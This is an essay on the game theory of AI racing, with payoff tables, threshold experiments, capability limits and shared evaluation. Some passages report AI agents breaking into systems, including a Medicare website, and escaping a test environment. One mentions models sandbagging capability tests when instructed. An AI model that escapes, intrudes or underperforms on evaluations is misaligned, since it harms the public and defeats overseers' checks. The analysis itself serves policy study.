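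Commercial pressure does encourage developers to provide the safety that customers notice. A business won't buy an AI agent that deletes its files, so developers work hard to prevent that without any treaty. The pressure is weaker when the danger falls on strangers. A customer gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops other customers from getting help making a pathogen, and may even find it annoying.

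Secrecy can also hurt the company that practises it, because even the most careful laboratory is exposed to accidents at laboratories that lack its containment methods. In the example with efforts of 9, 4 and 1, a gift that raises the lowest effort from 1 to 4 raises everybody's protection by the same amount, whereas the leading country would gain nothing by spending more on itself. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to give away its containment methods, much as the United States benefited from paying for vaccination in Africa.

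Blomquist and colleagues warn that a duty to share safety research may lead companies to invest less in it, since they would have to pay for it and hand over the results. Governments could address this by funding the research or buying the right to publish it, which would shift the cost to taxpayers, who also benefit.

### Safety that also makes AI stronger

Sharing is harder when a safety method also makes AI more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is the best-known example. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people.

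A safety method can make each AI system less dangerous and still increase the total danger. Suppose one system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a shared method cuts that to 1%. If the method also makes such systems cheaper or more useful, so that developers build three instead of one, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 3%. How often this happens is unknown, but a government will hesitate to share even methods that would make its rivals safer if it suspects this could happen.

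Blomquist and colleagues list work that they think can be separated from capability, including tests for safety properties, tools that detect harmful content, documentation standards and access controls. They list other work as entangled with capability, such as improving reliability and research on making models pursue the goals people intend. The boundary is not firm. Research on how models work inside, which they warn could help a rival, later appears among the work that developers could credibly separate from capability. Evaluation appears in both lists, and its place depends on how sophisticated the evaluating AI has to be. Some developers may use the vague boundary to present ordinary improvements as safety work, which the paper calls "safety-washing".

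The proposed Safety Project would face these difficulties too. It would have to decide which results were safety findings to publish and which were commercial innovations for its members, and many would be both.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on safety principles without the sensitive technical details. A country outside the main rivalries could be the intermediary, although the states with the most advanced AI are currently rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) looks for research that carries less risk of strengthening the other side, and suggests that shared protocols and ways of verifying what others are doing with AI may be suitable. Verification would be especially useful for a weakest-link good. The students' effort fell to 1 because they could not be sure of one another, and a government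 that can see others guarding their models has less reason to fear that its own effort is wasted.

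## Why rivals keep racing when all could lose

Unlike the students in the minimum-effort experiments, countries that build frontier AI can gain by doing less than the others to protect against a collapse, because the first to build a much more powerful system may win wealth, military strength and influence over everyone else. A country with a rival must therefore consider what happens if it slows down and the other doesn't, as well as how much protection is worthwhile.

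### A game for two countries

Suppose two countries can each choose to race or show restraint. If both show restraint, they develop AI slowly and safely, and each gets 50. If either races and there is no collapse, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −50. If there is a universal collapse, each gets −100, whether or not it raced. When only one country races, the chance of collapse is p, and that country wins if there is no collapse. When both race, the chance of collapse is 2p, and each is equally likely to win.

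Take p = 20%. A country that races alone has an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of −100, which averages 60. Its restrained rival has an 80% chance of −50 and a 20% chance of −100, which averages −60. If both race, there is a 40% chance of ruin. In the remaining 60% each country averages 25, halfway between 100 and −50, so the whole gamble is worth 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 100 = −25. The same sums for other values of p give these payoffs to one of the two countries:

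| p | Both restrain | It races, the other restrains | It restrains, the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | −60 | −25 |
| 30% | 50 | 40 | −65 | −50 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | −70 | −75 |

At 20%, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if its rival holds back, and −25 instead of −60 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get −25 each, although each could have had 50 by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a country certain that its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

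At 30%, each country prefers restraint if it is sure the other will restrain itself too, because a payoff of 50 is better than 40. But if it expects the other to race, it will race too, because −50 is better than −65. With these numbers, a country should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same.

At 40%, restraint pays whatever the other does: 50 beats 20, and −70 beats −75.

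The same payoffs set the boundaries between these cases. Racing alone is worth 100 − 200p, which falls below the 50 from mutual restraint once p passes 25%. Against a racing rival, racing is worth 25 − 250p and restraint is worth −50 − 50p, which are equal when p is 37.5%. A more dangerous technology can therefore leave both countries safer. When p is 20%, both race and face a 40% chance of ruin, but when p is 40%, both hold back and avoid it.

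### What changes a country's choice

A bigger prize makes racing more attractive. If the winner gets 120 instead of 100, racing alone at p = 30% is worth 0.7 × 120 − 0.3 × 100 = 54, up from 40 and more than the 50 from joint restraint. A country would then race even if it trusted its rival to hold back.

Fear of domination makes it much worse to be the only country that holds back, but it doesn't raise the payoff from racing against a restrained rival. Suppose losing is worth −90 instead of −50 because the loser expects to live under the winner's rule. At p = 40%, restraint against a racing rival is now worth −94 and racing is worth −79, so a country that would have held back regardless will now race if it expects its rival to. At p = 30%, a country must now be 78% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, up from 60%. Reassurance from a rival can calm this fear, but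 it doesn't reduce the incentive to race for a bigger prize.

Some people fear losing to a rival more than they fear catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

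The two governments may also disagree about p. If one thinks p is 20%, it will race whatever the other does. If the other thinks p is 30% and knows its rival's view, it will race too, although it would have held back if its rival had shared its estimate. If it thinks p is 40%, it will hold back while its rival races. In each case the less worried government determines how much danger both face. Rendall and colleagues make this point about AI projects in general. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at human-level AI, some led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

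A worse disaster would also strengthen the case for restraint. If each country lost 1,000 instead of 100 in a collapse, racing alone would stop being worthwhile once p passed about 4.5%, and restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did once p passed about 7%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10%. If that figure measured the risk that one country's racing adds, it would be more than enough to make restraint the better choice at this higher loss.

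These payoffs leave out war, one of the three dangers Rendall and colleagues describe, along with losing the race and losing control of AI. A country that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If racing also added 10 percentage points of risk from a war as bad as ruin, a country facing the payoffs for a 20% chance of ruin would face those for 30% instead. Rendall and colleagues think leaders who regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction are less likely to start such a war, but also less likely to guard against losing control of AI.

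### Cutting corners

Competitors choose how carefully to race as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, builds the AI first. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody, while a success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is their enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

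If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1, two teams that are wholly hostile to each other choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. With two teams whose enmity is only 0.5, it is zero.

In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's. When everything is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a team that learns it is only slightly ahead takes very few precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more mixed result for races between states. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they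 are close. Making capabilities public is safer than each state knowing only its own, except where a small lead almost decides who wins.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time between two unequal states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The state that is behind usually waits if it is only moderately hostile or has little chance of winning. A hostile state that is close behind gambles, because cutting corners is its only way to win. The shared risk falls if that state catches up.

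They also find that safer technology can increase the danger. In the two-country game, suppose a discovery lowers p from 30% to 20%. Two countries that trusted each other would have held back at 30% and faced no risk. At 20% both race, and the chance of ruin is 40%. Once countries are racing, further improvements reduce the danger. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when fear of the technology is holding the rivals back.

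### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous disaster may not deter a race. Two countries are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically all human mental work. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and the country that deployed it takes a prize V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. Their average payoffs are:

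- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. The country will deploy whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster (π) is 60%, the prize for deploying first (V) is 50, the cost of deploying (I) is 3 and the loss from a disaster (D) is 100. Deploying first is worth 30 − 40 − 3 = −13, and coming second is worth −40, so each country rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 5 to about 72. A worse disaster widens the region, which runs from 5 to about 672 if D is 1,000.

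This result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will certainly deploy. Tan defends it by saying that the model describes the end of a race already under way. But suppose there is some chance that the rival would wait too, in which case both get 0. In the example with D = 100, waiting is better if that chance is above 67.5%, and with D = 1,000 it is better above about 7%. So once there is real doubt about what the rival will do, the size of the disaster matters a great deal, because a country needs less trust to hold back when the disaster is worse. Tan's argument is strongest for a government that has already decided its rival cannot be stopped.

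Tan also shows how wanting to prevent a disaster can speed up a race. If a country believes its own system is safer than its rival's, it gains extra from deploying first because it prevents the rival's riskier attempt. This extra gain is D multiplied by the difference in safety, so the countries most afraid of disaster may hurry the most. Both rivals can believe their own system is safer, though at most one can be right.

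Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a country or company to deposit a large sum before deploying AGI and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To match the full social cost, the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan concedes nobody could pay, though a smaller sum would still discourage haste. The second is for rivals to promise beforehand that the winner will share the prize. In the two-country game, if the winner shared enough that both ended up with 25, racing alone at p = 20% would be worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0, and both countries would restrain themselves. But the winner might by then be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise.

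### When rivals can answer each other

In the two-country game each side chooses once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing flat out is no longer stable, and the firms can keep pace with safety knowledge without a government requiring it. In between, either can happen. These are the same three outcomes as in the table, even though the firms care only about profit.

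In this model, faster progress in safety encourages restraint, whereas Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements can encourage recklessness. The two findings are compatible. An improvement that makes reckless deployment less dangerous gives firms less reason to hold back. But when safety knowledge grows faster, firms that keep pace with it can also advance faster, so they lose less by holding back.

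Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. If a company can use a stronger model internally for months before anyone outside knows, it can build a lead before its rival responds. As the Medicare breach showed, internal systems can also do harm outside the company before outsiders know what those systems can do.

Trust has a similar effect. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), supposes that each firm fears its rival may be a fanatic who never stops. When that fear is strong, both firms race until disaster is certain. With more trust, they may stop at once or never stop. Faster news of a rival's actions doesn't always help then, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first. If the news travels fast enough, stopping becomes safe again.

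### The calls to slow down in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

These answers suggest that both men think the race is worse than joint restraint, but they don't show whether either would keep a promise that nobody could check. A company that put p at 30% would sincerely want a joint pause and would keep to it. At 20% it would also sincerely want one, since 50 is better than −25, but it would then gain by cheating. At 40% it would stop whatever its competitors did.

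The break-ins by AI agents over the summer gave companies a reason to stop without waiting for an agreement. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause further work in which its most capable models used outside tools until it had better safeguards.

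These pauses count somewhat against Tan's prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race. But each company was responding to failures of its own systems, and could have paused because of lawsuits, lost customers or ordinary caution, without any concern about collapse. A leader also risks little by stopping for two weeks. A long pause while a rival carried on would be much stronger evidence against the prediction, but no leading developer has made one.

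In September Amodei publicly called for companies to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for doing this. The request makes sense in terms of the game, because agreement alone is enough only if each side would keep its word, and tools for checking what others are doing are useful even if some wouldn't.

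Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. That worry is reasonable, because a freeze preserves everyone's position, which suits the leader best. But it doesn't show that the danger is small, since a rule can both protect incumbents and make people safer. Unlike rival countries, the American companies at least have a single government that can write a rule binding all of them.

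President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he said, adding that America was leading China and would continue to do so. Later that month he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on internal controls and auditing. A leader who believes the prize is that large will want to race even at risks that would make others stop. Trump may also think the risk is small, in which case he and Amodei could want the same things and still choose differently. Evidence about the danger might change a leader's estimate of the risk, but not their view of how large the prize is.

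### The case for staying ahead

Some people who want America to race take the danger seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead gives a country time to be careful. A country two years ahead can spend one of those years on safety and still finish first, but a country that pauses when it is level with its rival falls behind. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it to get safety right, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

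The models support part of this argument. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety rises directly with its lead. If China were certain to race, the United States would do better to race too when p is 20% or 30%. A government that slowed down alone would lose its influence over its rival's behavior, and with it any chance of making the technology safer.

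But a lead makes people safer only if the leading country uses it to pause and work on safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would regard a safety regime as an important goal. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has promised "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. The leading country can always find a reason to postpone the pause, since every month of delay seems to make its position more secure.

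A lead that allows one country to be careful may make its rival reckless, because in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile country close behind is the one most likely to cut corners. The rival could also steal the technology or attack before the leader finished. Aschenbrenner's plan would need China to accept defeat at each stage, first by letting America reach superintelligence and then by submitting to its terms. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the claim that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not serve even the racer's own interest.

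Much therefore depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2025 paper, say that it does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and that American companies with an interest in the idea have promoted much of the talk of a race. The United States has itself allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful AI chips to China, which is odd if it puts winning above everything else. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a government racing in secret would also deny it. If China is not racing, an American policy of racing could lead it to start.

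The United States kept building the atomic bomb after its rival was out of the race, which is an uncomfortable precedent for AI. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, but by late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason. The first test went ahead in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Some physicists had earlier worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but by then their calculations had made this look practically impossible. The project continued because it had acquired other purposes, including the war with Japan.

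A leader can also use its advantage to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the country behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the prize is large it works only for some sizes of lead. Sharing safety methods requires even less cooperation. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans too.

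## What happens when nobody knows where the danger point lies

In the models of the race, governments know roughly how much danger each choice adds. Some dangers instead build up with little harm until they pass a threshold and cause a collapse. A fish stock can shrink for years and still recover, but below a certain size it dies out. Loss of control over AI might work like this, if systems grew a little more capable and independent each year until people could no longer stop them. Countries find it far easier to stay short of the threshold when they know where it is.

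### A known threshold

Suppose ten countries must together contribute 50 units of protection, or each loses 20. A unit might be money spent on safety or a month's delay in training a stronger system, and each one sets the contributing country back by 1. If each country gives 5, the total is exactly 50. A country that withholds one unit saves 1 and loses 20, so nobody withholds. The countries don't need a world government to punish cheating, because a country that cheats would suffer from the collapse it causes.

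The ten countries can still fail to prevent the collapse. If the other nine give nothing, a single country would have to spend 50 to avoid losing 20, so it gives nothing either. All giving nothing and all giving 5 are both stable outcomes, but every country prefers the second. They only have to agree on who gives what, which they can do by treaty.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found that fear of a known climate threshold can make a treaty self-enforcing, provided the loss is large compared with the cost of avoiding it. In the example, if a collapse cost each country only 4, none would pay 5 to prevent it.

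### A threshold that could be anywhere

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the average is still 50, but withholding one unit raises the chance of collapse by only one percentage point. A country that withholds a unit saves 1 and expects to lose 1% of 20, or 0.2, so it withholds, although the ten countries together expect to lose 2. This holds however much the others give, so no country contributes anything and collapse is certain.

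When the ten knew the threshold, they should have contributed 50 in total, and they did. Now that they don't know it, they should contribute 100, since each unit costs 1 and saves the group 2. Each would give 10 and be safe, but they contribute nothing.

Whether cooperation survives depends on how wide the range of possible danger points is. In each row below, the countries start by contributing enough to be safe, and then one considers contributing one unit less.

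| Where the threshold may lie | Added chance of collapse | Cost to the country that withholds | Cost to all ten | Does withholding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 100 points | 20 | 200 | No |
| 45 to 55 | 10 points | 2 | 20 | No |
| 40 to 60 | 5 points | 1 | 10 | It makes no difference |
| 25 to 75 | 2 points | 0.4 | 4 | Yes |
| 0 to 100 | 1 point | 0.2 | 2 | Yes |

Countries contribute when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 20, which is the loss from collapse divided by the cost of a unit. A bigger loss raises this limit. If each country stood to lose 200, it would contribute even if the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100, because withholding a unit would raise its expected loss by 2, more than the unit costs.

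But when the threshold is uncertain, the loss from a collapse may have to be enormous for countries to keep to an agreement. Barrett gives an example with twenty countries in which protection gets more expensive as they do more of it. If they know the threshold is 600, they can keep to an agreement as long as a collapse would cost each of them at least 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, a collapse would have to cost each of them at least 8,703. If all twenty acted as one, the loss needed to justify the effort would rise only from 50 to 55 each.

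Uncertainty about the size of the loss weakens cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If each country might lose anything from 10 to 30 in a collapse, the average loss from crossing a known threshold is still 20, and no country holds back. Barrett's real-world example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Everyone knew the date but not how bad the failures would be, and the repairs went ahead. It is a weak test of cooperation, because most organisations were fixing their own computers for their own benefit.

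### What people did in the laboratory

In the first well-known experiment, players knew the target. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing it all.

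When the chance of loss was 90%, a player who gave €2 every round kept €20 if the others did the same, whereas each player could expect only €4 if nobody gave anything. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target. One group in ten reached it when the chance of loss was 50%, and none did when it was 10%. Those results are less surprising, because players who gave nothing could then expect to keep €20 and €36 respectively.

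Barrett blames the failures at 90% mainly on a rule against players talking. He shows that a treaty would have kept all six players cooperating. If one pulled out, the other five would do best to contribute €84 between them. The player who left could then put in the missing €36, or give nothing and probably lose everything. Either way, that player could expect to end with €4, compared with €20 for staying in.

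Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate and varied what they knew. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group fell short of the threshold, each member lost about €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, both nonbinding, and then chose their real contributions. A spinning wheel on the computer then determined anything that was uncertain.

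| What the students did not know | Average group contribution | Students who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 151 chips | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 chips | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200) | 77 chips | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 chips | 25% | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold undermined cooperation. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average, but contributed less than half of that. Students in these groups later said they had used proposals and pledges to get others to give. More than a third contributed exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Governments that don't know where an AI threshold lies might likewise take inexpensive precautions, such as testing and reporting, and avoid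 costly ones, such as slowing down.

In both failures under full certainty, a single student gave far less than he or she had pledged, and the whole group suffered the loss. A known threshold makes cheating irrational, but it doesn't protect a group from a member who behaves irrationally or miscalculates.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) used the same stakes and 500 more students to look for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. A chip cost €1 and returned €0.05 to the student who bought it, so the dividing line was a range about 16 chips wide (the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of a chip). When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When it lay somewhere between 145 and 155, four groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and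 the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, just past the dividing line, every group suffered the loss. Groups facing wider ranges did no better.

These students knew the range from the start and played once, whereas a real warning would come after years of doubt. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of a late warning on 240 students and staff at an Australian university, again in groups of six with $40 each and ten rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. The experimenters counted how many groups contributed at least $120, the true or average threshold.

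| What the groups knew | Average contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of exactly $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions, but the vague one did not. With only ten groups in each row, however, the difference between three successes and seven could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning gave $132, although that amount would have made any group safe for an extra $2 per member. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none, so warning of a possible danger point does some good even if no one can locate it.

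### How far this carries over to AI

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that frontier AI safety has the weakness these experiments exposed, because developers disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and can't see how others would respond to it. Mengesha also says that doubt about the consequences of crossing a threshold destroys cooperation, but the Magdeburg students cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss would be.

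Still, doubt about the consequences may matter more for AI than it did in Magdeburg. The students had the same information and faced the same average loss, but governments don't agree on what the average loss would be. In the worked example with a known threshold, a country that expects to lose 4 in a collapse will not contribute 5, whatever its neighbours believe. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), whether leaders pause depends on how bad they think losing control would be, and in some cases the country in front pauses while the one behind carries on.

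Some people doubt that AI has any such threshold, and that doubt affects a country's choice in the same way as a smaller loss. If the threshold would be at 50 but there is only a 20% chance that it exists, ignoring it gives each country an expected loss of 4, so each again refuses to contribute 5. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Even a 5% chance can support cooperation if the loss is huge. If each country would lose 1,000, its expected loss is 50, ten times its contribution. But if the threshold were also equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, withholding a unit would add only 0.5 to a country's expected loss, so the country would do better to keep the unit.

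The students also knew the odds, because the wheel was equally likely to stop anywhere in the range. Nobody can give such odds for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds of different thresholds, and others find no significant difference.

People can also create uncertainty on purpose. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) separates uncertainty that is inherent in a system, which research can reduce at a cost, from uncertainty created by misinformation. A company that wants to keep building may push governments across the dividing line by widening the range of danger points they find plausible, without having to prove that none exists. Joint scientific assessment could narrow that range, but the experiments suggest that this helps little until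 the range is quite narrow. The AI break-ins of 2026 were probably closer to the vague warning, since they showed that agents could escape a test environment but not how much more capable an agent would have to be before nobody could stop it.

Governments differ from students in ways that could help. They deal with one another for decades, can inspect as well as talk, and have far more at stake than €15. Only a few of them have frontier developers. Barrett's model allows cooperation under an uncertain threshold when the loss is very large, the range is narrow and the countries are few. He thought climate change fit these conditions poorly. AI may fit better on the size of the loss and the number of countries, but it fits worse on the range. If two countries bore the whole loss of 200 between them, and the threshold could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, withholding a unit would cost each country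 1 and save it 1, so they would be on the dividing line instead of far beyond it.

Rivalry, by contrast, makes countries more likely to withhold. Suppose that withholding a unit also gives a country a lead over its rivals worth 5, so that it gains 6 in all. A known threshold still deters it, because it would lose 20. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 45 and 55, its expected loss is only 2, so it withholds, even though the same range would have deterred it without the rivalry.

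### Capability limits as an agreed threshold

If nobody can find the real threshold, countries could set their own by agreeing on a capability limit, a level of ability that no AI system may pass, or may pass only with agreed safeguards. This would give every country the same number to aim at. In the Magdeburg experiment, more than four-fifths of the students who knew the threshold proposed exactly that number as the group's target. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point.

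In climate diplomacy, the 2009 Copenhagen Accord set a limit of 2°C of warming and described it as the scientific view, though scientists had not identified 2°C as the danger point. Within a year governments were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 mentions both. The limits gave governments a common goal, but their pledges have not been enough to meet it.

Crossing an agreed limit does not trigger the disaster that crossing a real threshold would. The economist Thomas Schelling told Barrett about an old speculation from the nuclear age that too many explosions might set fire to the atmosphere. If anyone could work out how many, governments could set off almost that number, and then nobody would dare to use another bomb. By contrast, politicians set the deadline themselves for the American "fiscal cliff" of 2012, a package of automatic tax rises and spending cuts meant to force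 Congress into a budget deal. The harm from missing it would have come on gradually, and Congress finished its deal about a day late.

Countries would therefore have to punish cheating themselves. Suppose the ten countries, with a threshold anywhere from 0 to 100, agree to contribute 50 in total and to abandon the agreement if anyone falls short. Each pays 5 and still faces a 50% chance of losing 20, for an average loss of 15, compared with 20 if the agreement fails. A country that withholds its 5 gains 4 if the others carry on, but ends up 5 worse off if they all stop. The threat works only if the others would really stop. In Barrett's theory, the threat is weak because all ten would do better to restore the agreement after a breach, and a country thinking of cheating knows this. He prefers penalties that cost the countries imposing them less, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal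 Protocol on the ozone layer.

The ten would also do better to agree on a total of 100, because each would contribute 10 and face no risk. The AI equivalent is a limit at the cautious end of the plausible range, which is harder to negotiate because it forbids systems that may well be safe.

Measurement matters as much as punishment, because a limit that nobody can measure precisely is another uncertain threshold. "Dangerous hacking ability" is too vague to enforce, but two governments might both be able to check whether a system breaks into at least half of a set of 100 test networks without human help. They would have to agree on how hard the testers should try and keep the networks secret from developers, who could otherwise train a system to pass or fail. Failing a test does not prove that a system lacks the ability. In 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge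 when researchers instructed them to, while still doing well on tests of harmless knowledge. The tests would also have to cover systems that companies use only internally, like the agent that broke into the Medicare website.

Computing power is easier to measure than what a system can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a figure a developer can estimate before training starts. Inspectors could also check it against chips and electricity use. But computing power is only a proxy for ability. If developers need half as much of it each year to reach the same ability, a limit just low enough to cover a dangerous system today will miss an equally capable one next year.

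Mengesha describes the capability triggers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have, which call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level. Each company sets its own triggers and plans its own response, so the triggers don't yet give rivals a common point to coordinate on. Anthropic has also said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. That is understandable in a race, but it lets the most careless company loosen the limit for the others. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and governments would file, in advance, what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger that response. Those that failed to act could forfeit a bond.

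A limit would also need regular revision. As safety research advances, a limit fixed today would eventually forbid systems that had become safe, and companies would press to scrap it. It matters to stop before the limit because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause does not remove the risk from systems already past the safe level. That risk lasts until safety knowledge catches up with them.

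## Shared analysis of AI risk

Most governments could not tell for themselves whether an AI system had passed a capability limit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly in February, reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. These countries rely on what a few companies and foreign institutes publish.

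### Why one evaluation can serve every government

A published evaluation is a public good, like other published safety research. If a British team shows that a model can plan a cyberattack by itself, a ministry in Nairobi can use the result as easily as one in London, so each government has a reason to wait for others to do the work.

Working separately also wastes the time of scarce specialists. Suppose 200 people worldwide can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a thorough test takes 20 of them three months. If ten governments each test the same model, they occupy all 200 specialists with one system. If they share the work, they can test ten systems in the same time. Some repetition is still useful. If each team independently has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, two teams will both miss it 4% of the time and three teams less than 1% of the time, so a tenth team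 adds almost nothing.

A joint finding is also harder to dismiss. Suppose the Chinese government thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and American officials announce that it is. Beijing may believe that the Americans would say so 90% of the time about a dangerous model and, because the warning suits American companies, 60% of the time about a safe one. The announcement should then raise its estimate only to about 14%. If a joint team would also flag a dangerous model 90% of the time but a safe one only 10% of the time, the same announcement from that team should raise the estimate to 50%.

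Better analysis may not make governments more cautious, because in the two-country game a lower estimate of the danger can start a race. But governments could dismiss a team that never reported good news as easily as they could dismiss a rival.

### Two reports for governments

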